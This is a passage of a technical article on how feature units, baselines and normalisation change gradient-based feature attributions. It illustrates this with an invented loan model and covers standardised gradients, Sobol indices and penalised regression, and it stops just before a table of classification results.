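# How input scale and normalisation change the meaning of feature attributions

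## Background: scores for inputs measured in different units

In machine learning, a feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a model, that describes how each input bears on a single prediction. Many common methods compute these scores from slopes, which measure how fast the output changes as an input changes. Slopes cannot be compared directly when the inputs are measured in different units. In a model that assesses loan applications, for example, the slope for income is per dollar and the slope for age is per year, so anyone who wants to rank the two inputs must first convert the slopes to a common scale. There are several ways to do this, and the ranking can depend on which one is used.

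### Models, slopes and attributions

A model here is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), its features, and returns one number f(x), its prediction. Training adjusts the constants inside the function until its outputs fit a collection of past cases. Attribution comes after training, when the constants are fixed. Many models sort cases into classes and finish by converting a raw score into a probability. For these models, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, takes the raw score as f.

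The partial derivative of f with respect to one feature, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the prediction changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so at the point (1, 3) an increase of 0.01 in x₁ adds 0.03 to the output. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives. Training a neural network also uses gradients, but those are slopes of the error with respect to the network's parameters. In attribution, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, they are slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. In a linear model, which is a weighted sum of its features, each slope is the feature's weight and is the same everywhere, whereas in a neural network the slopes vary from one input to the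 next.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as a rule that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d importance scores. They also explain why the prediction alone cannot settle what the scores should be: there are d unknowns and only one prediction to pin them down, so infinitely many lists would fit. Researchers therefore lay down properties that the scores ought to have. The most widely shared is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between this prediction and the prediction for some other input x′:

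φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

That other input is the baseline, the reference against which a method measures contributions. Common choices are an input of all zeros, the population mean and a case drawn from the data. Sarpong and Commey show how much attributions depend on this choice, using the same product function, f = x₁·x₂, at the point (1, 1). They apply integrated gradients, which averages the slope for each feature along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies that average by the change in the feature. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature gets 0, because its value doesn't change, and the second gets 1. The model and prediction are the same in both cases, and both attributions are correct for their baselines.

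### Pixels and table columns

Gradient attributions were first developed on images. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trace the practice to Simonyan and colleagues, who displayed the size of each pixel's slope as a heatmap. Every pixel value is an intensity on the same bounded scale, so a given change in brightness is the same size at every pixel and the slopes can be compared directly. One still has to decide which intensity stands for "nothing there", and the usual all-black picture is only a convention.

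Tables of data are rarely this uniform. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that every pixel carries the same type of signal, while the columns of a table can differ in range and even in type, since some can be continuous and others categorical. *Effectiveness of Deep Image Embedding Clustering Methods on Tabular Data* (2022) gives age, salary, height and weight as examples. Inputs that differ in unit, typical size or type are called heterogeneous inputs.

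Lending decisions often use inputs measured in different units. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that there is no natural way to convert between a longer time in a job and a higher salary. Salaries vary by thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, while years in a job vary by far smaller numbers. Comparing the two requires a shared scale that the raw figures do not provide.

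Practitioners routinely put features on a common scale in two ways. Z-scoring subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Min–max scaling maps the smallest observed value to 0 and the largest to 1, although some use −1 and 1, as the course notes *Data Preprocessing* do. The notes treat both methods as preparation for training and say that rescaling makes sense if the features have different scales or units but should be about equally important to the learning algorithm. Using these methods for training does not establish whether one standard deviation of income and one of age should also count as equal steps in an explanation.

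### An invented loan model

A small invented example will help to keep the methods apart. A lender's model has three features:

f = 0.00004 · income + 0.05 · age + 1.0 · homeowner

| Feature | Unit | Population mean | Standard deviation | The applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | dollars | 50,000 | 20,000 | 52,000 |
| Age | years | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| Homeowner | 0 or 1 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 1 |

The mean of 0.6 for the last feature says that 60% of the population own their homes.

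The output f is the log-odds of approval. If p is the probability of approval, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2. Log-odds are useful here because they can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1 and a weighted sum can fall outside that range. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* describes the standard model of this kind as linear in the log-odds. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For example, adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds.

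For this applicant, f is 4.58, which means odds of about 98 to 1 and a probability of 0.99. An input with every feature at its population mean gives 4.85, although no real person could have the mean home-ownership value of 0.6. An input of all zeros gives 0. Any scores that satisfy completeness must therefore add up to −0.27 if the baseline is the population mean, and to +4.58 if the baseline is zero.

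The model is deliberately linear, so its slopes are the same for every applicant and cannot be the reason two methods disagree about this applicant.

### A slope times a presumed change

What remains is the other half of the calculation. Each score under discussion has the form

score of feature i = slope of f in feature i × presumed change in feature i

A slope is a rate, so it gives a change in the output only for a chosen change in the input, just as a speed gives a distance only for a chosen length of time. The methods differ mainly in the input change they assume.

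| Score | Slope | Presumed change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | at the input | one unit, in whatever unit the data use |
| Standardised gradient | at the input | one standard deviation |
| Gradient after min–max scaling | at the input | the whole observed range |
| Gradient × input | at the input | the feature's own value, i.e. its distance from zero |
| Integrated gradients | averaged along the straight line from the baseline | the difference from the baseline |
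| Baseline Shapley value | averaged over all orders of switching features from baseline to actual value | the difference from the baseline |

The raw gradient implicitly multiplies the slope by a change of one unit, which is easy to miss because multiplying by one doesn't alter the formula. The score therefore depends on the unit. The baseline Shapley value also involves a product of slope and distance, although computing it requires no derivative. One switches a feature from its baseline value to its actual value and records the change in the output. For a smooth model, each such change equals the distance moved times the average slope along the way.

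Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define a feature's relevance score as the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at a reference point x̃ where the model's output is zero, multiplied by xᵢ − x̃ᵢ. The formula comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight one near a chosen point. The scores do not account for the part of the prediction that comes from the curvature this approximation drops. A linear model has no curvature, so a feature's contribution is exactly its weight times its difference from the baseline. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) starts from this linear case.

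Curvature is also why some methods average the slope instead of using its value at one point, which is accurate for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose we want to explain the applicant's probability of approval, 0.99, instead of the log-odds. The probability curve is almost flat there, with a slope of about 0.01 with respect to the log-odds. Multiplying that slope by 4.58, the whole distance back to log-odds of zero, predicts that the probability will fall by about 0.05. It actually falls by 0.49, from 0.99 to 0.5.

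### Three questions a user may have

Which change to assume depends on what the user wants to know. The gradient works well for showing how a small change in one input would affect the prediction. Montavon and colleagues use the example of a network that detects cars in pictures. Its gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car in the first place. For the loan applicant, the gradient shows how a little more income would change the log-odds.

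Counterfactual explanations, which lenders and lawyers know, are closely related. They name a change that would have reversed the decision, such as 5,000 dollars more in income. Both kinds of answer describe how the model behaves when all other inputs stay fixed, but in practice changing one input sometimes changes others. Barocas and colleagues point out that a person who raises their income by taking a better-paid job also resets their length of employment, which the lender's model may count against them.

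An engineer checking a model, or a regulator, may care more about which features matter in general. *VARSHAP* (2025) calls this global importance, a single value for each feature's average influence, as opposed to a local attribution for one individual. Slopes alone can't measure global importance, because a feature with a steep slope does little to separate the predictions for people who hardly differ in it. The measure must also account for the feature's spread in the population.

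The applicant is more likely to want to know what produced this prediction, which depends on the applicant's own values. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) notes that, for a linear classifier, sensitivity analysis returns the squared or absolute weight regardless of the input, while a decomposition of the prediction uses both the weight and the input value. The results can differ greatly. Koenen and Wright describe a feature with a large coefficient, and so great overall importance, whose contribution vanishes for a person whose value is near the baseline.

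Their simulations support this. They trained 200 networks on synthetic data in which they knew the true effect of every feature on every case, then correlated each method's scores with those effects. For continuous features, the gradient's correlations scattered widely around zero, so it explained individual predictions little better than chance. In another simulation, only ten of twenty features affected the outcome, and the task was to identify those ten. The gradient did this almost perfectly when the effects were linear. This result doesn't show that the gradient ranks features well in general, because a slope of zero is zero in any unit, and separating relevant features from irrelevant ones is easier than ordering features that all matter.

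Explaining what produced a prediction also requires choosing a baseline, and in lending this choice has a legal history. Regulation B, a US rule, requires creditors to give reasons for refusing credit. Barocas and colleagues quote two methods that its official interpretation suggests. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed.

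Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how the choice of comparison group changes Shapley values. They trained a model on data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, to predict whether borrowers would default. The model gave one high-income borrower a score of 0.28, too risky to accept. When they compared this borrower with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts received 0.10, and credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants only, recently opened accounts received 0.11, credit score and income 0.02 each, and debt-to-income ratio 0.03. A borrower who saw only the first set of numbers would conclude that income had played no part in the rejection.

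## Why the raw derivative depends on units

The raw gradient is the simplest of these scores to compute because it needs no baseline or data about the population. But its value depends on the unit of each feature, and whoever designed the data file usually chose those units for reasons unrelated to explaining predictions.

### The chain rule

Suppose the lender stops recording income x in dollars and records it in units of c dollars, so that the new feature is u = x/c. The old model would misread the new numbers, so the lender rewrites it as g(u) = f(c·u) and leaves the other features alone. This is re-expression: nobody retrains the model, and every applicant gets the same prediction as before. The chain rule gives the slope of the rewritten model:

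∂g/∂u = (∂f/∂x) · (dx/du) = c · ∂f/∂x

If x is an amount in dollars and u = x/c, a one-unit step in u covers c dollars, so the derivative of the output with respect to u is c times the derivative with respect to x. Moving the zero point doesn't change the derivative, because adding a constant to x doesn't alter dx/du. The derivative with respect to temperature is therefore the same in kelvins as in degrees Celsius, but 5/9 as large in degrees Fahrenheit, because a Fahrenheit degree is 5/9 the size of a Celsius degree.

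In the loan model, let c be 100,000. The weight on income becomes 4.0 and the applicant's income becomes 0.52. Their product is 2.08, exactly as it was with 0.00004 and 52,000, and the prediction is still 4.58. The ranking by raw gradient is another matter:

| Income recorded in | Income slope | Age slope | Homeowner slope | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 0.00004 | 0.05 | 1.0 | Homeowner, age, income |
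| Thousands of dollars | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.0 | Homeowner, age, income |
| Tens of thousands | 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.0 | Homeowner, income, age |
| Hundreds of thousands | 4.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | Income, homeowner, age |

Changing units can reverse the order of any two features with non-zero slopes a and b. If the first feature's unit is made c times larger, its slope has size c·|a|, which exceeds |b| exactly when c is greater than |b|/|a|. Income overtakes age once its unit is larger than 1,250 dollars, and overtakes homeownership once it is larger than 25,000 dollars. With a free choice of units, features with non-zero slopes can be put in any order. A change of unit preserves only the sign of each slope and whether it is zero.

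The ranking of features by raw derivative still depends on units when the model is nonlinear. The slopes vary between applicants, but income is measured in the same unit for all of them, so changing that unit may reverse the order for some applicants and not others. For any finite set of applicants whose income slopes are all non-zero, a large enough unit of income makes income rank first for every applicant.

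Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, reports a regression of the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1549 in miles. (The last two figures imply an unrounded slope of about 0.0244 per inch.) All three describe the same fitted line. The t-statistic, which is the slope divided by its standard error, stays the same because the standard error changes by the same factor as the slope. The statistical evidence that height predicts earnings is therefore equally strong in all three units, even though the slope varies by a factor of about 1.6 million.

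A similar problem affects gradients with respect to a network's internal weights. In each attention head, a component of the networks behind language models, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one by c and the other by 1/c therefore leaves every output unchanged but rescales their gradients by 1/c and c. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that such rescalings can put the heads' gradient scores in any order. When Kim pruned heads from one sentiment classifier according to these scores, accuracy was 94.84% under one scaling and 50.92%, about chance, under another.

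Kim correctly notes that gradients with respect to the inputs avoid this problem, because they depend only on the function and not on how its weights are written. But changing the input units changes the function itself. The loan model for income in dollars and the loan model for income in hundreds of thousands of dollars give the same output for the same person, but they are different functions because they return different outputs for the number 52,000.

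### Why slopes in different units have no order

The slopes for income and age can't be compared directly because they have different units, just as 3 dollars per kilogram can't be compared with 2 dollars per hour. *Taylor decomposition importance factors*, from the documentation for OpenTURNS, a library that engineers use to study uncertainty, gives the same warning about partial derivatives in general.

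Derivatives with different units can't be ranked against each other, even when one of the features has no unit. Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena (2018), in *Which parameters are important?*, consider a system whose parts fail at random times. They describe each part with a Weibull distribution, a standard model of such times, which has a scale parameter, whose unit involves time, and a shape parameter, which is a pure number. They write that "no conclusion on the ranking is possible" from the derivatives alone about which parameter matters more for the average time to failure. Similarly, the homeowner flag's slope is in log-odds, and comparing it with a slope in log-odds per dollar requires choosing a number of dollars.

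Physicists have long treated units as part of the description, not of the thing described. In *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to machine learning. They use the term passive symmetries for changes in how an investigator writes down the data, which cannot change the facts. They argue that methods should respect such changes exactly, which a ranking by raw gradient does not do. They also define a vector strictly, as a list of numbers that have the same units and transform together when the axes are rotated. By this definition, a list of features such as income, age and homeownership is not a vector, which is a problem for two common uses of the gradient.

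### The length and direction of a gradient

People often summarise a gradient by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, and treat that as the model's overall sensitivity. For the loan model, this sum adds a squared rate per dollar to a squared rate per year. The length is about 1.00 with income in dollars and 4.12 with income in hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Textbooks also describe the gradient as the direction of steepest ascent: of all steps of a given length, the one along the gradient raises the output most. But the length of a step that combines dollars, years and a change in homeownership depends on the units chosen for each. With income in dollars, the steepest direction adds 0.00004 dollars of income for each unit of homeownership. With income in hundreds of thousands of dollars, it adds 4.0 units of income, or 400,000 dollars. These amounts of income differ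 by a factor of ten billion, which is c squared, because the slope is c times as large and each unit is worth c times as many dollars.

*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) explains this with the example of a mountaineer reading a map. On an accurate map, the steepest route crosses the contour lines at right angles. If the map has been sheared sideways, a route at right angles to the printed contours leads somewhere else, although the mountain hasn't moved. The mountaineer can still measure distances on the ground, where a metre north and a metre east are the same length, but dollars and years have no such common measure.

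Anyone who uses the plain list of partial derivatives has therefore already chosen a way to measure distance between inputs. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013), which concerns the training of network weights, describes the implicit assumption that the coordinates form an orthonormal basis, meaning that the axes are at right angles and one unit along each has the same length. For the loan model, this would make one dollar, one year and becoming a homeowner equally long steps. *A Generalized Approach to the Method of Steepest Ascent* derives a formula under which any direction can count as the steepest, given a suitable measure of distance or scaling of the variables. Rescaling features one at a time gives slightly less freedom, since each feature must still move in the direction that raises the output.

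The predicted effect of a given change is the same in any unit. *Objectivity in continuum mechanics, an introduction* (2023) compares an observer who measures in feet with one who measures in metres. Their gradient vectors differ, but they have the same differential, which multiplies each slope by a small change in its input and adds up the results. For the loan applicant, an extra 1,000 dollars adds 0.00004 × 1,000 = 0.04 to the log-odds when the unit is one dollar, and 4.0 × 0.01 = 0.04 when the unit is 100,000 dollars. Both slopes are correct, and the error comes only from ranking features by their slopes.

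### Features that share a unit but differ in size

Arbitrary units are easy to confuse with a separate problem that remains even when all the features share a unit. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, has an example of both. It fits a linear model to 1985 data on 534 American workers to predict the base-10 logarithm of hourly wage. Union membership, a yes-or-no flag, has the largest coefficient, with an absolute value of 0.117. The coefficients per year are 0.055 for education, 0.035 for experience and −0.031 for age.

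Union membership ranks above education only because of the units chosen. If education is counted in four-year blocks, its coefficient becomes 0.219 and it moves above union membership. The order of education and experience depends less on units, since both are in years and switching both to months divides both coefficients by 12. But a year is a much bigger step in education than in experience, because the standard deviation is 2.6 years for education and 12.4 for experience. When the tutorial multiplies each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation, experience ranks above education. The same problem arises with two investments of very different size, even though both are in dollars.

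I would not call the per-year order a mistake, though.

An adviser who compares another year at school with another year at work needs the raw slopes of wages against each. Someone who asks why wages differ so much between workers also needs to know how widely each feature varies. When one feature is measured in dollars and another in years, ranking them by raw slope answers neither question.

### Flat slopes are a different problem

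Some gradients are misleading for reasons unrelated to scale. Sarpong and Commey describe saturation, where a feature has changed the prediction substantially but the slope at the input is close to zero. Suppose the loan model ignored all income above 60,000 dollars. The income slope for an applicant who earns 90,000 would be zero, even though their log-odds would be 1.6 higher than those of an otherwise identical applicant who earns 20,000. Changing the unit of income would not help, because multiplying a zero slope by c still gives zero.

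The unit problem can occur without a flat region. The original loan model is linear in every feature, and its ranking still reverses when the units change. The two problems can also occur together without interacting. If one explains the applicant's probability of approval instead of the log-odds, the flat part of the probability curve shrinks all three slopes by the same factor of about 100, so their order stays the same.

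### What the raw gradient is right for

A raw slope gives the effect of one more dollar or one more year without any conversion. The scikit-learn tutorial describes this as an advantage of unscaled coefficients, since a reader can see directly what the model predicts for an additional year of education. Gelman likewise keeps some variables on a familiar scale. In a model that predicts election results from unemployment, the slope is in percentage points of the vote per percentage point of unemployment, and rescaling by the standard deviation would only obscure that. When the recorded unit is awkward, one remedy Gelman lists is a round unit, such as tens of years for age or tens of thousands of dollars for income.

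The sign of the derivative is also safe to use, because it shows whether raising an input raises or lowers the output, whatever the units. Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues separate this question of trend from the question of which inputs matter most. In a curved model, the trend holds only near the input values where the derivative is taken.

Raw derivatives can be compared between features when the features share a unit and the same step is plausible for each. For example, a lender's model might include credit-card debt and car-loan debt, both in dollars. An applicant with 1,000 dollars to spare can pay down either debt, so the step is the same for both. If the model is close to linear over that amount, the raw derivatives show which repayment would help more.

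### Models trained on normalised data

Practitioners may object that they rarely train neural networks on inputs in raw units such as dollars. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) present *NeuralSens*, software that computes the partial derivatives of neural networks, and advise users to normalise the inputs first because the derivatives may otherwise depend on each variable's scale and mislead. On this view, the reversals in the loan example result from a beginner's failure to normalise the inputs.

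Normalising removes the dependence on whether an input was entered in dollars or thousands of dollars, but it does so by substituting another unit. After z-scoring, each slope is per standard deviation, which makes it the standardised gradient. A standard deviation is easier to justify as a unit than a dollar, but the choice still needs justification. Koenen and Wright also test scaling by the largest absolute value in the training data, which makes that value the unit. In both cases, the unit is chosen during preprocessing, where the person reading the explanation may never see it. Surace and colleagues make a related complaint that dividing each variable by its mean or maximum replaces one arbitrary constant with another.

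The derivative also depends on where the system normalises its data. Some systems normalise the data before it reaches the network, and others do it in the network's first layer. The predictions are the same either way, but software that differentiates with respect to the network's input returns a slope per standard deviation in the first case and a slope per dollar in the second. For income in the loan example, the two slopes differ by a factor of 20,000.

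Training on normalised data can change the model, whereas re-expressing a trained model's derivatives in another unit never does. Many training methods penalise large coefficients. The penalty is tiny for a coefficient of 0.00004 per dollar but large for the equivalent 4.0 per hundred thousand dollars, so the unit influences what the model learns. In the scikit-learn tutorial, with the penalty set close to zero, normalising the inputs before training gave much the same result as scaling the coefficients afterwards. With a stronger penalty, two models trained in different units can give different predictions for the same person. Converting both models' gradients to the same unit with the chain rule removes the difference due to expressing them in different units, and any difference that remains comes from the fitted models.

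## Normalising the inputs: slopes per standard deviation

One way to compare income with age is to ask how much the output changes per standard deviation of each. For feature i, the answer is its standardised gradient,

sᵢ = σᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation in a chosen population. A slope in log-odds per dollar times a number of dollars gives log-odds, and so does a slope per year times a number of years. The scores therefore share a unit, and one can rank them.

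### The gradient of a re-expressed model

Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the inputs before training, but someone who already has a model trained on raw units can get the same kind of slope without training another. Let z = (x − μ)/σ be the z-score of a feature with mean μ. Then x = μ + σz, and the model re-expressed for z-scores is

g(z₁, …, z_d) = f(μ₁ + σ₁z₁, …, μ_d + σ_d z_d)

The function g gives every applicant the same prediction as f, and by the chain rule its slopes are ∂g/∂zᵢ = σᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The standardised gradient of f is therefore the ordinary gradient of g. You can compute it without writing g down, by multiplying each raw slope by its input's standard deviation.

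The choice of unit cancels. If the lender records income in units of c dollars, the slope becomes c times as large and the standard deviation 1/c times as large, so their product stays the same. Moving the zero point changes neither the slope nor the standard deviation. For the loan model, the scores are:

| Feature | Raw slope | Standard deviation | Standardised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.00004 per dollar | 20,000 dollars | 0.80 |
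| Age | 0.05 per year | 15 years | 0.75 |
| Homeowner | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With income in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the slope per standard deviation is 4.0 × 0.2, which is again 0.80. Ranking the features by slope per standard deviation exactly reverses their ranking by raw slope with income in dollars. A standard deviation may not be a fair unit of comparison, particularly for homeownership, which can't change by its standard deviation of 0.49.

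In a curved model, the score is only a first-order estimate of the effect of a full standard deviation. In the earlier variant, where income above 60,000 dollars has no effect, the standardised gradient at the applicant's income of 52,000 dollars is still 0.80. But another 20,000 dollars would raise the log-odds by just 0.32, because only the first 8,000 dollars count.

*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) recommends the same correction for a related score, the average absolute slope of a network's error with respect to each input. If the inputs have different ranges, the user should multiply each input's average by that input's standard deviation. If the score averages squared slopes instead, the multiplier is the squared standard deviation.

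Attributions for standardised inputs can also be converted back to the original units. *Explaining a model that uses standardized features*, a tutorial for the Shapley-value library SHAP, fits a linear model to z-scored housing data and then displays the explanation against the original values, without refitting the model. The Shapley values need no conversion, because transforming features one at a time doesn't affect them, but a gradient with respect to a standardised input has to be divided by σ.

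### Shares of the output's variance

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how variation in a model's inputs affects its output. There, the standardised gradient often appears divided by the standard deviation of the output, σ_y:

(σₓ/σ_y) · ∂y/∂x

This sigma-normalised derivative has no units. It measures how many standard deviations the output changes per standard deviation of change in the input. Dividing every score by the same σ_y doesn't change the ranking, but it gives the squared scores a useful meaning.

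Consider a linear model y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d with independent inputs. Adding a constant doesn't change a variance, multiplying a quantity by β multiplies its variance by β², and the variances of independent quantities add up. So

σ_y² = β₁²σ₁² + … + β_d²σ_d²

Dividing both sides by σ_y² shows that the squared sigma-normalised derivatives sum to 1. OpenTURNS calls these squares importance factors. It applies them to other models by treating each model as identical to its tangent at the average input.

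In the loan example, the squares of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.49 add up to 1.44, so σ_y is about 1.20. If the three features were independent, income would account for 44% of the variance in log-odds, age for 39% and homeownership for 17%. Income's standardised gradient is 1.6 times that of homeownership, but its share of the variance is 2.7 times as large because the gradients are squared.

Independence is a strong assumption here, since older people often earn more. If income and age had a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the output would grow by 2 × 0.3 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.36, to about 1.80, and the squares would sum to only 0.80 of that. The remaining fifth comes from the correlation between income and age, and the formula does not divide it between them. The standardised gradients would not change.

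### Slopes across the whole input space

A tangent at the average input can miss what a curved model does elsewhere. The total Sobol index uses changes in the output across the input distribution instead of slopes. To compute it, we take random cases, redraw one input from its distribution while keeping the others fixed, and record the change in the output. The index is half the average squared change, divided by the output's variance. For a linear model, the change is β times the difference between two independent draws, and the average square of that difference is 2σ². The index is then β²σ²/σ_y², the square of the sigma-normalised derivative.

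Estimating Sobol indices takes many runs of the model, which is a problem when each run takes minutes. Morris proposed a cheaper method in 1991, and Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, later refined it. The analyst first maps every input to a scale from 0 to 1, then picks a random point, raises one input by a step Δ and computes its elementary effect:

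dᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x)] / Δ

For an input spread evenly over its range, an elementary effect is a slope per full range, measured over a finite step. In the loan model, every elementary effect of income would equal 0.00004 times the income range the analyst chose. Each path through the input space changes the inputs one at a time, so it takes d + 1 runs for d inputs. Ten paths for a model with 20 inputs take 210 runs.

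Morris summarised the effects of each input by their mean and standard deviation. The mean can hide an important input, because positive and negative effects cancel. For example, the function (x − ½)² falls and then rises between 0 and 1, and its average slope is zero. Campolongo and colleagues therefore average the absolute values. This loses the direction of the effect, but comparing the new average with Morris's mean recovers some of it. If the two have the same size, increasing the input always moves the output in the same direction.

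In one of their tests, on a function with nine inputs in three groups, the groups had average absolute effects of 7.9, 1.1 and 0.7 and total Sobol indices of 0.995, 0.010 and 0.001. Both measures rank the groups in the same order, but the weakest group scored 9% as much as the strongest on the first measure and about 0.1% as much on the second. In another test, with three groups of similar importance, the group with the smallest average effect had the second-largest index.

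A related approach averages the squared derivative over the input space. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, prove that for independent, normally distributed inputs

total Sobol index of feature i ≤ average of [(σᵢ/σ_y) · ∂f/∂xᵢ]²

The right-hand side is the squared sigma-normalised derivative, averaged over the population. For a linear model, the two sides are equal. On a smooth test function with 15 such inputs, the right-hand side exceeded the index by at most 26%. An analyst can therefore safely discard an input if its average squared slope, scaled this way, is tiny. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes these averages as a scalable alternative to a full Sobol analysis.

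Ranking the inputs that remain is riskier. Sobol’ and Kucherenko give a counterexample with four inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1:

f = (x₁ − ½) + (x₂ − ½) + (x₃ − ½) + (x₄ − ½) + 50 · (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½)⁵

The total Sobol indices are 0.289 for both x₁ and x₂, and 0.237 for both x₃ and x₄. The average squared slopes are 1.22, 3.26, 1.00 and 1.00, which would make x₂ more important than the other three inputs together. This happens because the fifth power is almost flat in x₂ over most of the range and steep near the ends. The slope in x₂ reaches 8.8 in one corner, while the slope in x₁ never exceeds 2.6. A steep slope over a short distance changes the output only a little, but squaring gives it a lot of weight. Normalising can't correct this ranking, because all four inputs already have the same range and the same standard deviation.

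Slopes are even less useful for models built from decision trees, whose output is a series of flat steps. The derivative is zero on every step and undefined at every jump, so *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) warns against estimating derivative averages from a tree-based approximation of a model.

### Normalising before training

Whether training a new model on normalised data produces a different function depends on the training method.

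Ordinary least squares picks the linear model with the smallest sum of squared errors. Its predictions don't depend on the units of the inputs, because every line for income in dollars has an equivalent for income in thousands of dollars, with a slope 1,000 times as large and the same errors.

Decision trees are also unaffected by units. A tree splits the data with questions such as "is income above 40,000 dollars?", and changing the unit changes only the number in the question. *Ranking Perspective for Tree-based Methods with Applications to Symbolic Feature Selection* (2024) notes that multiplying an input by a constant leaves the predictions unchanged. A curved transformation that preserves order, such as a logarithm, leaves the possible splits of the training data unchanged but can move the threshold between two training cases. Galili (2016), in *Splitting matters*, points out that new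 cases near a threshold may then get different predictions. For example, if a tree splits halfway between training incomes of 10,000 and 100,000 dollars, the threshold is 55,000 dollars. If it splits halfway between their logarithms, the threshold is about 31,600 dollars, so a new applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars falls on different sides in the two trees.

### How a penalty brings the unit back

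Ridge regression adds a penalty on large slopes to the squared error. With one feature, and with the means of x and y subtracted, it chooses the β that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − βxᵢ)² + λβ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = P/(Sₓₓ + λ), where Sₓₓ is the sum of squares of the centred feature and P is the sum of its products with the centred outcome. Without the penalty, the slope would be P/Sₓₓ.

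Now record the feature as x′ = x/c. The sum of squares becomes Sₓₓ/c² and the sum of products P/c, so the fitted slope per new unit is

(P/c) / (Sₓₓ/c² + λ) = c · P / (Sₓₓ + λc²)

Dividing by c converts it back to the original unit. Compared with the least-squares slope P/Sₓₓ, the penalty has shrunk the slope by the factor

Sₓₓ / (Sₓₓ + λc²)

With Sₓₓ = 100 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.99 at c = 1 and 0.50 at c = 10. Recording a length in centimetres instead of millimetres would therefore halve the fitted effect. The chain rule cannot undo this, because the model fitted in centimetres responds half as strongly to the same physical change.

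Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, derive the same factor for models with many uncorrelated features. Here c is the number the analyst divides a feature by. If c is the feature's standard deviation, then c² = Sₓₓ/n for n cases, and the factor becomes n/(n + λ) for every feature. Z-scoring thus makes ridge regression shrink every feature's coefficient by the same proportion, whatever the feature's original units.

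They also fitted the lasso to four real datasets, once after z-scoring and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. The lasso penalises the absolute sizes of the slopes and sets some of them to exactly zero, and they chose the penalty strength by cross-validation. They then converted all the slopes back to the original units, so the remaining differences come from the fits. On a housing dataset, one slope was −1.4 after z-scoring and −0.78 after the other normalisation, and another was 0.27 after z-scoring and zero after the other. On a chemical dataset, triazines, the five largest slopes after z-scoring were all zero after the other normalisation, so those five features would get credit for a prediction under only one of the two normalisations.

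### Networks and gradient descent

Input units affect what a neural network learns even without a penalty. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a feature x enters the network through a weight w. If the feature becomes x/c, the weight w′ = cw gives the same output. But the error's slope with respect to w′ is 1/c times as large, so w′ moves 1/c times as far in each step, and the equivalent change in w is 1/c² times as large. Changing income from dollars to thousands of dollars therefore slows learning about income by a factor of a million, all else equal. If all weights share one step size, a step size small enough for income in dollars hardly moves the weights for age.

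Common refinements adapt the step size for each weight, which weakens this dependence but generally doesn't remove it. *Adaptive scale-invariant online algorithms for learning linear models* (2019) presents two training methods for linear models, both unaffected by the scale of any feature. It suggests that a version for networks could make normalising the inputs unnecessary.

Pinheiro, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Feature Scaling In Machine Learning*, measured how much scaling matters in practice, with 14 types of model, 12 scaling methods and 16 datasets. One task was to sort 13,611 beans into seven varieties from 16 measurements. The share of beans in the test set that each model classified correctly was:

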